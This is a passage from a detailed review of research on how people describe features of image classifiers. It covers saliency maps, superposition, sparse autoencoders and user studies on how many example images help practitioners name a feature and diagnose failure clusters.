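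Some participants saw no explanations. Others saw saliency maps from one of two common methods, or an artificial map that the researchers had designed to reveal the answer. Each kind of map appeared either with the examples only or with the new images as well. People without maps were right 67.8% of the time. Among those with maps, SmoothGrad produced both the highest score, 80.0% when its maps appeared with the examples only, and the lowest, 48.9% when they also appeared with the new images. None of the six results with maps differed significantly from 67.8% once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons.

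Im and colleagues conclude that explanations nevertheless helped people describe the models more accurately. Their figures support this only for the artificial map, and only in this task. Of the people with that map, 5 of 12 (41.7%) mentioned how the models differed on cars, compared with 1 of 6 (16.7%) without maps and 3 of 24 (12.5%) with real saliency maps. The groups were so small that the difference between having the artificial map and having no map could easily be chance.

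In a second task, participants predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a model's answer. Here saliency maps seem to have made descriptions worse. When the model had found no train or bus, blurring the image did not change its answer. Five of the six people without maps noticed this, but only 3 of the 24 with real maps did. One person with maps wrote that the model "looks for streaks of similar colour that form a pattern". People may have paid so much attention to the highlighted regions that they missed the simpler rule.

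These maps explain single predictions, while Barlow's heatmaps show one feature across several images, so the result may not apply to Barlow. Still, it is a reason to doubt that the enthusiasm of the 14 Microsoft practitioners would have led to better decisions.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Most later studies with practitioners are small, and none of those below repeats Barlow's test with more people. Like Barlow, the recent tool SAEfarer ranks a model's features by how they relate to its errors, so people don't have to go through all of them. But *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents it for models that classify text, not images.

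When researchers did ask people to describe images, they again counted whether people gave a description. In the study of *ASAP* (2026), a tool for finding visual patterns in AI-generated images, all participants supplied the requested labels and rated the tool highly. Four practitioners compared *HiBug2* (2025), a method for finding slices, with its predecessor, and all four preferred *HiBug2* on every criterion, including the coherence of the slices. These results don't show how often people's descriptions were correct.

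Other researchers have made the naming step easier or removed it. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students marked concepts as spurious or not in six debugging sessions. These models predict named concepts before they predict a class, so the students had to answer only Barlow's second question. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), Panigrahi and colleagues studied 24 people with varying knowledge of birds and machine learning. Participants could filter explanations, edit images and see words attached to the highlighted parts of a bird. They found relevant information faster and learned more about the model, but the controls also caused new difficulties.

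Everyday practice seems to have changed little. In interviews for *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (2025), many practitioners still relied on manual inspection, and one had written scripts to record the details of every failure in a table. Participants in *Seeing through the Eyes of AI* (2026) described similar habits of looking at the metrics and then perhaps at some of the errors. In that study, they moved around a room while live heatmaps showed what a model responded to. One participant walked up to a can of beans, saw that the heatmap lay mostly on the printed text, and guessed that the model was using it. Someone with the real can could test that guess in seconds by covering the label. The Microsoft practitioners had only a fixed set of pictures, so they could not test their descriptions.

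## What makes a feature hard to describe?

The Microsoft practitioners had trouble with features that seemed to mix concepts, such as sky and wires. They also had trouble relating a feature's activation to how an image looks. These problems have different causes, so a display that solves one may not help with the other.

### Sky and wires

Suppose the six most activating images of a feature all show overhead wires against the sky. The feature might detect wires alone, which usually hang in front of the sky. It might respond to wires and to sky separately, or only to the combination. Photographs that contain just one of the two would settle the matter:

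| What the feature responds to | Wires against a brick wall | Empty sky | Wires against the sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wires alone | High | Low | High |
| Either one | Medium | Medium | High |
| Only the two together | Low | Low | High |

Only the feature in the middle row is polysemantic, meaning it responds to two or more unrelated concepts. But for all three features, the most activating images may come from the last column, so a person who sees only those images cannot tell which kind of feature they are looking at.

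Heatmaps are of limited help in describing a feature. In a ResNet-50, a heatmap is normally a grid of 7 by 7 values, so each value covers about 2% of the picture, and a patch that contains a thin wire against the sky is still mostly sky. In vision transformers, which process an image as a set of small patches, the highlighted location can itself be misleading. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) point out in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* that these networks mix information across the whole image, so a highlighted patch may merely occur alongside whatever raises the activation. One of their features seemed to detect open mouths but also needed eyes and a nose. When they inserted patches into images, the patches they had found by tracing the activation back to the input restored the activation better than the most strongly highlighted ones. This shows what the feature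 needs, but not whether people who see the better patches would describe it correctly.

P5, one of the Microsoft practitioners, found a different kind of mixture and complained that the model used the same features for "zebra patterns and spatulas". Zebras and spatulas rarely appear in the same photograph, so co-occurrence can't explain why both are in the top images. The feature may still have a single meaning. Many spatulas have parallel slots, and a feature that detects parallel light and dark bars would respond to both. Whether a feature looks polysemantic therefore depends partly on whether the viewer thinks of a description that covers everything in the pictures. P5 proposed that the model use more than one feature, which makes sense only if the two things are unrelated.

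### More concepts than units

Researchers usually explain polysemantic features by superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units and so cannot give each concept its own unit. Barlow's network has 2,048 units in its penultimate layer to distinguish 1,000 classes, and each class has its own parts, colours and typical surroundings.

A small invented example shows how this can work. Four units represent six concepts, and each concept activates a different pair of units.

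| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wires | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog's nose | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Buckle | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Flame | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Handle | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Someone trying to name unit 1 would find that it responds to skies, wires and dogs' noses. The network can still tell these concepts apart as long as a picture contains only one of them. For example, it can recognise sky by adding units 1 and 2, because the sum is 2 for sky and at most 1 for any other concept.

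Mistakes arise when concepts appear together. A picture with wires and a flame sets all four units to 1, so the sum of units 1 and 2 is again 2, even though the picture has no sky. A picture with a sky and a handle, or with a dog's nose and a buckle, would produce the same four values. Superposition therefore works well only if each picture contains few of the concepts.

The example also shows why a case like sky and wires is confusing. Unit 1 has a value of 1 for a photograph with only sky or only wires, and 2 for a photograph with both. If the dataset has enough photographs of wires against the sky, they will fill the list of most activating images, as they would for a feature that responds only to the combination.

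### Sorting heatmaps of birds

People can reveal how mixed a feature is by sorting its images into groups before naming anything. In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) had five annotators do this for 12 bird species. They first trained a small extra network to condense the classifier's 4,096 features into five for each species, with almost no loss of accuracy. For each image, they kept only the features that together supplied at least 90% of the positive evidence for the species. This left an average of 1.2 to 2.9 features per image, depending on the species, and about 1,500 heatmaps in total.

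Annotators saw all the heatmaps for a species together, without knowing which feature each one came from. They sorted them into groups, such as "eye" or "wing", and could leave any heatmap out. The researchers then compared the groups with the features, using a measure called purity. If $n_{fc}$ is the number of heatmaps from feature $f$ that an annotator put into group $c$, and $N$ is the number of heatmaps the annotator grouped, then

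$$\text{purity of features}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_f \max_c n_{fc},\qquad \text{purity of groups}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_c \max_f n_{fc}.$$

A feature with 30 heatmaps in "eye", 20 in "wing" and 10 in "beak" would have a purity of 50%, the share of heatmaps in its largest group. Averaged over annotators, feature purity ranged from 37% for the common tern to 77% for the red-winged blackbird. So even the best single name for each tern feature would fit, on average, little more than a third of the heatmaps that annotators had grouped.

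Group purity was generally higher, from 59% for the common tern to 90% for the northern fulmar. But the fulmar's 60 images produced only 73 heatmaps. If one feature supplied a heatmap for every image, it would account for 82% of the heatmaps, and an annotator who sorted them at random would get a purity of about 82%.

Low purity doesn't prove that the features were polysemantic. An annotator who separates open wings from closed ones lowers the purity of a feature that simply detects wings. The groups were also all parts of one species of bird, which are much more closely related than a zebra and a spatula. However, the extra network was trained to make its features as independent of one another as possible, and annotators still saw several things in many of them.

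The five annotators agreed more on how to group the heatmaps than on what to call the groups. When the researchers matched two annotators' groups one to one, on average 78% of the heatmaps that both had sorted fell into matched groups. The names of matched groups often differed, and one annotator's "eye" could be another's "head". Hamidi-Haines and colleagues warn that such labels do not mean quite the same thing to everyone. This suggests that the agreement score in Barlow's crowd study, which compares only words, may understate how often workers saw the same pattern.

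For most species, annotators left between 20% and 40% of the heatmaps unsorted. Some of these highlighted the edge of the image or an unclear part of the background. Others made sense but had too few similar heatmaps to form a group, since the instructions didn't allow groups of one or two. The annotators mostly left out the same heatmaps. Heatmaps named by all five annotators were the most common, followed by heatmaps named by none. The difficulty therefore seems to depend more on the heatmap than on the annotator.

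Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *ConceptExplainer*, asked people what made a concept hard to understand. Their tool cuts the images of a class into patches and groups patches that produce similar activations. Ten people with no expertise in deep learning were asked to pick out the groups they could not understand for two classes and explain why. The paper does not tally the answers and reports only that some groups "did not present a uniform pattern", which sometimes left participants stuck.

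One participant was puzzled by tiger stripes in a group for the tiger cat class, then realised that the class contained mislabelled photographs of tigers. A group can therefore look mixed because the labels are wrong, even if the network has learned a clear pattern. Splitting the network's features into simpler ones would not correct those labels.

### Splitting features apart

If single units mix concepts because of superposition, a person might do better with features that combine units in the right way. In the invented example, the sum of units 1 and 2 is a better guide to sky than either unit alone. Sparse autoencoders, which *FailSAE* uses to explain CLIP's errors, try to find such combinations automatically. In the version used in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), the autoencoder computes

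$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b.$$

$x$ is the list of activations in one layer, and $z$ is a much longer list of new features. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. The second formula rebuilds the activations from those few values. Training adjusts the matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the offset $b$ to make $\hat x$ as close to $x$ as possible.

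An ideal autoencoder for the four-unit network would learn the six rows of the table. A photograph of wires against the sky gives the activations (2, 1, 1, 0), which the autoencoder would express as sky plus wires, the only two rows that add up to them. It could not determine which concepts were present from (1, 1, 1, 1), because three different pairs produce those activations.

Real autoencoders aren't given a set of correct concepts to learn. They are trained to reconstruct activations accurately from few features, and nothing in the training checks whether a person can recognise those features. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that accurate reconstruction and sparsity may be necessary for features people can understand, but are not sufficient. They tested 27 combinations of autoencoder, network and dataset, and all reconstructed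 the activations well, explaining 89% to 99% of the variance. But when a language model described the features and used its descriptions to predict activations on other images, the average correlation with the true activations was below 0.45 for every combination. The language model worked from captions of image patches, so poor captions may explain some of the errors.

### Are the new features clearer to people?

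*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* compared autoencoder features with single neurons in a blind test. For each layer, the researchers drew 640 visualisations at random from the two kinds. Raters saw the most activating images and patches with their class labels, and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the feature was interpretable. Because the researchers' knowledge of the field might have biased them, they also recruited 16 students without specialist knowledge. Both groups rated the autoencoder features significantly higher than the neurons in every layer.

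These ratings, like those in Barlow's crowd study, are impressions that nobody checked. The researchers also report that when they could not describe a feature briefly, its top images often still made the pattern clear, so a rater who answered "yes" may not have been able to name it. Autoencoders do not remove every mixture. When the researchers sorted 6,600 autoencoder features into categories, they needed one for "polysemantic" features and another for "uninterpretable" ones. Features in the middle layers were harder to understand than those in early or late layers, and some represented abstract things such as the space between two objects.

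In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) recruited 481 people for three experiments in which answers could be scored as right or wrong. They used convolutional networks, the family that includes Barlow's ResNet-50. In each forced-choice trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activate a feature and nine that contrast with them, then picked which of two new images belonged with the first nine. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

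The new features in these experiments did not come from sparse autoencoders. The researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation, which also rebuilds a table of activations $A$ from a small dictionary of patterns:

$$\min_{Z\ge 0,\;D\ge 0}\;\|A-ZD^{\top}\|_F$$

Each column of $D$ is one pattern across the units, and $Z$ gives how strongly each image contains it. No entry may be negative, which suits layers whose activations are never negative. For each of 80 units per network, the researchers learned ten patterns from the whole layer's activations on the 300 images that activate the unit most. They then compared the unit with the pattern that was most often the strongest in those images.

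| Experiment | Correct with single units | Correct with dictionary patterns |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, contrasting images of similar subjects | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, contrasting images of similar subjects | 77.1% | 81.5% |

All three differences are statistically significant. In the first experiment, participants could sometimes succeed without recognising the pattern. If all the contrasting images showed monkeys, for example, a participant could choose the new image without a monkey. The second experiment used similar subjects in the two sets to reduce this problem, and dictionary patterns lowered the error rate from 23.8% to 14.9%. Colin and colleagues say that this control only partly removed the problem.

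The effect of depth matters most for Barlow, which takes its features from near the end of the network. People recognised dictionary patterns more easily in deeper layers, but their recognition of single units showed no significant trend, so the patterns' advantage was greatest near the end. However, both networks in these experiments had ordinary training, and the advantage might be smaller in a robust model.

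Participants still gave the right answer for single units more than three-quarters of the time, so superposition does not make most units unrecognisable. But they did not have to name what a unit detects, and a person who can match a new photograph of wires to nine others may still not know whether the sky matters. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) did ask people to describe autoencoder features from vision transformers in their own words.

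A cleaner feature also cannot simply replace the one in a Barlow rule. If the rule splits images by a unit that responds to both sky and wires, a good description of a pure "wires" feature does not describe that unit. Using the new features would require repeating Barlow's feature selection and retraining its decision trees.

When a feature's images contain both sky and wires, the most direct way to show a practitioner what it detects would be a few photographs with only one of the two, each with the feature's activation. None of these studies tested whether such photographs improve people's descriptions. Sorting a larger set of heatmaps into groups would reveal mixtures like zebras and spatulas, and Hamidi-Haines and colleagues have shown that people can do this sorting, but it would not separate things that always appear in the same picture.

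### Describing what is weak or missing

A person may be unable to describe a failure cluster even when the feature has one clear meaning, because the pictures illustrating the feature show high activations, while the cluster usually has low ones. In the appendix by Singla and colleagues, the failures lie below the threshold for all 44 one-question rules except the maillot rule. This is unsurprising because a feature that helps predict errors in a class often detects something typical of that class, and the classifier makes more errors when it is missing.

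In the purse example, the threshold is close to the middle of the class, so a person has to work out from six extreme images what separates one half of all purses from the other. Even if all six were purses, they would make up less than 0.5% of the class. An image just below the threshold of 0.3641 may look the same as one just above it, although only images below the threshold fall into the failure cluster.

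The same activation can also mean different things. A Barlow feature is an average over a grid of 49 values, so an activation of 0.3641 could come from five values of about 3.6 and zeros elsewhere, or from 0.3641 at every point. A small but obvious buckle and a faint resemblance to one across the whole picture would then have the same activation.

Singla and colleagues named feature 404 "dog nose", but readers can learn little about a cluster from that name alone. For images that the standard model classifies as French bulldogs, errors concentrate where this feature is below 0.2946. For images that the robust model classifies as boxers, the threshold is 1.6458. An activation of 1 is therefore high for a French bulldog image but low for a boxer image. By the calculation used for purses, about 18% of the French bulldog images and 54% of the boxer images fall below their thresholds. More than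 half of the boxer photographs are unlikely to lack a nose. The dogs in that cluster may be small, turned away or in shadow, but readers couldn't tell this from the name.

The bird study offers some evidence that weak activations are hard to name. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues found that one strong activation dominated the classifier's decision in most images. Annotators tended to leave the others unnamed, apparently because they were too weak to indicate a recognisable concept.

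People also have trouble predicting how strong an activation will be. In the study by Chiaburu and colleagues, 16 participants described two autoencoder features and then predicted activations in new images on a scale from 0 to 2. Most correctly named the features as branches and water. The correlation between participants' predictions and the true values averaged only 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, and it varied a good deal from person to person. The language model, which had to rely on captions, scored 0.66 and 0.88.

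Six of the 20 test images did not activate the feature. Only seven of the 16 participants recognised that this was so for all or almost all of the six, and those seven had written more detailed descriptions than the others. With two features and so few people, this is only weak evidence, but Barlow users have to make the same judgement. A word like "water" may be enough to recognise a clear example but too vague to tell when the feature is absent.

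### Five descriptions for one feature

If a feature's weak activations had a meaning of their own, a person could describe them separately. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) investigates this with an automatic method. Earlier methods looked for labelled concepts that coincide with a feature's highest activations, typically the top 0.5%. The paper's method instead uses a standard clustering algorithm to divide all of a feature's non-zero activations into five ranges, and looks for a separate description of each.

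The method needs images in which people have outlined and labelled objects, scenes and colours. It combines up to three labels with "or", "and" or "and not", and chooses the combination whose outlined area best matches the places where the feature's value falls into the range. The measure of fit is intersection over union,

$$\mathrm{IoU}(L,r)=\frac{\sum_x |M_r(x)\cap S(x,L)|}{\sum_x |M_r(x)\cup S(x,L)|},$$

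where $M_r(x)$ is the part of image $x$ in which the feature's value lies in range $r$, and $S(x,L)$ is the part that the combined label $L$ covers. A value of 1 means that the two areas are identical.

In the lowest range, the best description was often something like "black or blue or grey", and many different features shared the same few descriptions. To find out why, the researchers ran the method on an untrained network, whose activations carry no learned meaning, and got similar descriptions in every range. They therefore call a range "unspecialised" if it gets one of these default descriptions. The table shows their results for the last layer of a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of Barlow's network.

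| Range of activations | Features with an unspecialised label | Average fit (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 93% | 0.27 |
| Second | 37% | 0.15 |
| Third | 1% | 0.12 |
| Fourth | 0% | 0.10 |
| Highest | 0% | 0.09 |

The lowest range has the best fit only because three common colours together cover much of any picture. The fit for the highest range is poor in absolute terms, so even the specific descriptions capture only part of what activates a feature.

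Above the lowest ranges, descriptions often became more specific as activations rose. One feature, for example, responded to streets in increasingly specific settings. Medium activations also tended to surround the object that the highest ones picked out. Other features responded to unrelated things at different levels, and one went from windmills to closets to amusement parks. After reading the labels for 128 features, La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85% of them to be polysemantic across the whole range, though they stress that this judgement is subjective. An earlier study that considered only the highest activations had found 31%. A unit that looks clear in its top images may therefore respond to unrelated things at lower levels, and a threshold in the middle of the range could separate images by any of them.

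The classifier uses low activations even though the method finds no specific concept for them. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), a later account of the method, reports an experiment in which researchers blocked activations one range at a time. Blocking a lower range changed predictions about as much as blocking only the very highest activations.

These ranges do not correspond exactly to Barlow's clusters, because La Rosa and colleagues sort the values at individual places in an image and leave out zeros, while Barlow sets its threshold on the average over the whole image. But if low values usually have no specific meaning, asking what a weak buckle activation looks like may be the wrong approach. The images below the threshold may share nothing beyond the lack of a prominent buckle, in which case a person would have to look elsewhere for the reason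 the classifier gets so many of them wrong.

An obvious display for this purpose would show images from several points in the activation range and mark the threshold. Below the threshold, it should include both correctly classified images and failures. The Microsoft practitioners could look at the images in each cluster, but Singla and colleagues do not say whether the images were ordered by activation.

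Parts of this display exist elsewhere. The tool in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* shows a histogram of each feature's activation values next to its error rate, though only for text. Participants explored a model freely in two-hour sessions, so the study could not isolate the histogram's effect. Colin and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of single units with dictionary features in a language model. The rater in that comparison saw examples from across the activation range, but the only rater was one of the authors. For images, *Salient ImageNet* had workers compare stronger with weaker activations, all within the top 5% of the class. La Rosa and colleagues evaluated their five descriptions with automatic scores and their own inspection, so it remains unknown whether reading them would help a person understand a cluster like the purses.

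## How many examples, and of what kind, does a person need?

The Microsoft practitioners who got stuck on a feature wanted to see more than five examples. Singla and colleagues give that number in their account of the sessions, but elsewhere in the paper they write that Barlow shows six images per feature, and they do not explain the difference.

Researchers choose the number of examples by convention. *Salient ImageNet* used five images per feature, Wong and colleagues used six, Colin and colleagues used nine, *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* used 15, and one study of slices showed people 20. No published study seems to have looked for the smallest number that lets people describe a feature correctly.

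There is probably no single minimum number of examples, because it depends on which wrong guess the images have to rule out. Suppose a share $p$ of a feature's strongly activating images would show someone that their guess is wrong. If a tool picks $k$ of the strongly activating images at random, the chance that none of them shows this is $(1-p)^k$. The table applies this formula to two invented features. One responds mostly to zebras, but one in five of its images shows a spatula instead. The other detects only wires, but 19 out of 20 of its images also contain sky.

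| Images shown | Chance of seeing no spatula | Chance that every image has sky |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% |
| 6 | 26% | 74% |
| 9 | 13% | 63% |
| 15 | 4% | 46% |
| 59 | Almost 0% | 5% |

With 15 images, a person would almost certainly notice the spatulas, but would still have a 46% chance of seeing sky in every picture. They would need 59 images for a 95% chance of seeing wires without sky, although one photograph chosen to show this would be enough. Real tools show the images with the highest activations instead of a random sample. If those images are more alike than the rest, a person would need more of them.

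### From one image to nine

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, came closest to directly testing how many examples a person needs. They used the same kind of forced-choice test as Colin and colleagues. In the standard version, participants saw nine images with very high activations and nine with very low ones, then chose between two new photographs, one from each extreme. After each choice, they learned whether they were right. The features came from many layers of GoogLeNet, an older image classifier trained in the ordinary way.

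In the first experiment, ten people who knew this kind of network judged 45 features. They chose correctly 92% of the time with natural photographs as reference images, 82% with synthetic images, and little better than chance (50%) with no reference images. The result for synthetic images may not apply to Barlow's feature attacks, which start from a photograph and use a robust model.

In the second experiment, 10 experts and 13 lay people judged 80 features. They saw either one or nine images from the top of each feature's range, with or without the same number from the bottom.

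| Reference images | Correct with photographs | Correct with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| One highest | 73% | 64% |
| Nine highest and nine lowest | 91% | 72% |

Even a single photograph helps a good deal. If people either recognise the pattern or guess, 73% correct means they recognised it in 46% of trials, and 91% means they recognised it in 82%.

We can't credit this whole gain to the number of top images, because the lowest images changed too. Borowski and colleagues found that both additions tended to help. But the lowest images can raise the score without showing anyone what the feature detects. Some participants said they picked out the weakly activating photograph first and then chose the other one. The experiment tested no number of images between one and nine, so it doesn't show when adding more stops helping. In pilot sessions, participants preferred nine images to four,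 but this doesn't show that nine made them more accurate.

Some features remained difficult even with 18 reference images. For one feature, only four of the ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly with photographs, but nine did with synthetic images. For another, nine chose correctly with photographs, but the synthetic images failed. Ten answers per feature is very few, but the pattern suggests that a different kind of image can help where more images of the same kind might not. Borowski and colleagues thought that features were hard when their reference images were very diverse, when the decisive part was small, such as an eye, or when the common pattern did not match any human concept. They also say they were often surprised that participants chose correctly, so a correct choice is weak evidence that someone could name the feature.

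Experts and lay people did not differ significantly, although Singla and colleagues claimed that engineers would probably do better than crowd workers. Knowing how these networks work does not seem to help much with spotting what a set of pictures has in common. But with only 23 people, the study could have missed a moderate difference, and experts might still have an advantage when they have to write a description.

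### Knowing which part of the image matters

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people know which part of an image activates a feature, which the forced-choice test does not show. They took a photograph that strongly activates the feature and made two copies, each with a square patch over part of it. They placed the patch where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants saw nine reference images and were asked to choose the copy that activated the feature more.

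Fifty crowd workers took part in each of five conditions. Without reference images, they were right 60% of the time, probably because covering the main object in a photograph often reduces the activation. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible would have scored 63%. With nine reference images of any kind, accuracy was 66% to 68%. The two lead researchers also took the test and did only 1% to 6% better than the crowd workers, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain the low scores.

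Nine images thus added only six to eight percentage points to what people could guess from the photograph alone. In the earlier forced-choice test, natural photographs had raised accuracy from near chance to 92%. People can apparently become very good at recognising the kind of image that activates a feature while learning little about which part of the image is responsible. An engineer needs to know that part in order to mask buckles or photograph monasteries without greenery.

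Two of the conditions resemble Barlow's display. In one, Zimmermann and colleagues blurred all but the most important patch of each reference photograph, which does roughly what a heatmap does. In the other, they combined five photographs with four synthetic images, much as Barlow combines photographs with feature attacks. Neither condition did better than nine plain photographs.

This does not prove that heatmaps are useless. The patches had a fixed size and shape, so they could not always isolate the part that activated the feature. Some pairs of copies differed little in activation, and accuracy tended to be higher when the difference was larger. The network also had ordinary rather than robust training, which makes synthetic images less informative.

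### What heatmaps and feature attacks add

The workers in Barlow's crowd study thought the extra views helped. When Singla and colleagues asked which view was most useful, 43.18% of answers named the heatmap, 17.67% the feature attack and 32.14% both. But no workers described features from the photographs alone, so these answers don't show whether either view made descriptions more accurate or reduced the number of images people needed.

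The paper's landscape and monkey examples, described earlier, show which kind of ambiguity each view can remove. A heatmap can distinguish ground from sky and water because the three occupy different parts of the picture. More photographs of the same kind of landscape would not have done this.

A heatmap is less useful when the highlighted part changes from picture to picture, as it does for the monkeys, or when two things the feature might detect are in the same place. In an example from *Salient ImageNet*, the heatmap covers both a cougar and some wires. The feature attack strengthens the wires, which shows that the feature detects them.

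A feature attack can also leave a viewer unsure what the feature detects. In the monkey example, the limbs and tails appear against green, and a viewer cannot tell from the picture alone whether the green matters.

### Five images from one class

The best evidence that five images can be enough comes from *Salient ImageNet*, in which crowd workers judged whether each feature was part of the object or spurious. For each feature, they saw the five images that activated it most among those the network assigned to the class, along with heatmaps and feature attacks. They also saw a definition of the class and three example photographs.

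A second group of workers then compared the five highest and five lowest of the top 65 images for each of these 160 spurious features. For 95% of the features, the majority saw the same attribute in both sets. A judgement based on five images therefore usually holds for about 60 more. However, the task was easier than Barlow's, because someone can tell that a feature lies in the background without naming it.

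*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the work to the remaining 768 ImageNet classes, adding 3,840 class-feature pairs. Workers judged 468 of these to be spurious, bringing the total to 630 out of 5,000. (The original study reported 160 spurious pairs, but subtracting 468 from 630 gives 162.) The researchers also tested whether a feature's heatmaps focused on the same attribute across the top 260 images of a class, or about 20%, rather than only the top 65. Workers judged this from 15 of the 260 images, including the five with the lowest activations.

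| Type of feature | Pairs | Same attribute throughout | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the object | 4,370 | 4,216 | 96.48% |
| Spurious | 630 | 547 | 86.83% |
| All | 5,000 | 4,763 | 95.26% |

The check failed for 13% of spurious features but for fewer than 4% of features that are part of the object. This is probably because nearly every photograph of a dog shows its face, while only some show a collar or a lawn. When the collar is missing, a feature that detects collars may respond weakly to something else. The difference matters for error analysis because engineers particularly want to find spurious features, and a few top images are a less reliable guide to them.

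The success rate for spurious features also fell from 95% in the top 65 images to 87% in the top 260. The two checks covered different sets of features and asked slightly different questions, so the wider range may not be the only reason for the drop. The larger check drew ten of its 15 images at random from the top 255, so it mostly left out the five images that workers had used to make their original judgement. It tested whether the attribute stays the same across the range more than whether the top five images reveal it.

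Even 260 images do not extend down to most of Barlow's thresholds. Singla and colleagues list 21 one-question rules for label groupings in which the failures lie below the threshold. By the calculation used for the purses, the median rule puts about 55% of the class above its threshold. Only one threshold, for the robust model's tiger cats, falls within the top 20% of its class. The other 20 lie outside the range that the workers checked, so the workers did not see borderline images for those rules. Five images may be enough for a person to recognise what strongly activates a feature within a class, but the studies give no reason to think that five are enough to recognise a borderline case.

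### When the new image is less extreme

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann et al., 2023), a larger forced-choice study that compared standard and robust networks, also tested new photographs with less extreme activations. The researchers first chose the two new photographs from the very top and bottom of each feature's activation range, and people were right about 80% of the time with natural reference images. They then repeated the test for two networks, a standard ResNet-50 and one trained with CLIP, keeping the reference images at the extremes but drawing the new photographs from around the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activations.

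Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, and with synthetic reference images it fell almost to chance. Nearly every feature became harder as the new photographs became less extreme. The features that people found easiest at first did not reliably stay easy, so success on the most activating images is a poor guide to how well someone understands a feature's ordinary behaviour.

The test would be unfair if weaker activations meant something different from strong ones. Zimmermann and colleagues checked the distribution of activations and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate group of images at the top. They concluded that the feature probably behaves similarly across this range, but a smooth distribution can't guarantee that. La Rosa and colleagues found features that respond to unrelated things at different levels, and their activations could overlap enough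 to form one smooth curve. In that case, people taking the test or trying to describe the feature would fail because the reference images left out part of what it detects.

These percentiles refer to all of ImageNet, while Barlow's thresholds divide a single class. A purse near the middle of its class could be in the top few percent of all images for a buckle feature, since most ImageNet classes have no buckles. The sharp drop may therefore occur in the range where an engineer has to tell a purse above the threshold from one below it.

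### Choosing which images to add

A request for more examples can mean several things, each of which a tool would have to meet differently. The simplest response is to show more of the images that activate the feature most. This takes almost no extra computation, since the tool has already computed the activations, and it should expose mixtures like zebras and spatulas. But it does little for cases like sky and wires, and it doesn't show images that activate the feature less strongly.

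Practitioners who can't tell how a feature's appearance changes with its activation need images from across the range. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, show how a tool could find them. They sort all the images in a class by how strongly they activate its spurious features. If a class has several such features, they first put the activations on a common scale and then average them:

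$$\text{spuriosity}(x)=\frac{1}{|S(c)|}\sum_{i\in S(c)}\frac{r_i(x)-\mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

Here $r_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$ on image $x$, $S(c)$ is the set of spurious features for class $c$, and $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ are the mean and standard deviation of feature $i$'s activations within class $c$. The top-ranked otter images show water, and the bottom-ranked ones show otters on land. A Barlow user could sort the purses by feature 1456 alone and look at the photographs with activations just above and below 0.3641.

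The lowest-ranked images within a class are more informative than the lowest in all of ImageNet. For a buckle feature, the lowest images overall might be fields and fish, which would teach people little about purses. The lowest within the class would be purses that lack whatever the feature detects. Wang and colleagues call such images natural counterfactuals and use them to interpret spurious features, but they did not test whether people describe a feature better after seeing them. The comparison does not isolate one cause, because an otter on land may also differ from an otter in water in its pose, the light and the distance from the camera. The few lowest images may also look quite different from the rest of a failure cluster that contains nearly half the class.

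A counterexample contradicts a particular guess about what a feature detects. If someone thinks that feature 1456 detects buckles, counterexamples would be photographs of purses with a clear buckle that activate the feature weakly, or of purses without a buckle that activate it strongly. A tool can't select these by activation alone, because the choice also depends on the person's guess. The person would have to search for them, or enter the guess so that the tool could search for images that contradict it.

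Editing an image gives a cleaner contrast. The two copies in the 2021 occlusion test differ only in which patch is covered, so any difference in activation must come from the patches. Zimmermann and colleagues used such pairs to test people, but a tool could show them as explanations, with the activation printed under each copy. A practitioner could then cover the buckle and see whether the activation falls. Singla and colleagues suggest that future versions of Barlow should let people test hypotheses by making specific changes to the data.

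## Does a fitting description identify a real failure?

Someone who reads "feature 1456 < 0.3641" as "no buckle" is claiming that the classifier often gets purses without buckles wrong. Barlow's figures do not test this claim. The 41.79% error rate is for all images below the threshold, whatever they show, and Singla and colleagues did not measure the error rate on purses without buckles. In their study with the 14 Microsoft practitioners, a fluent but false description would have counted as a success.

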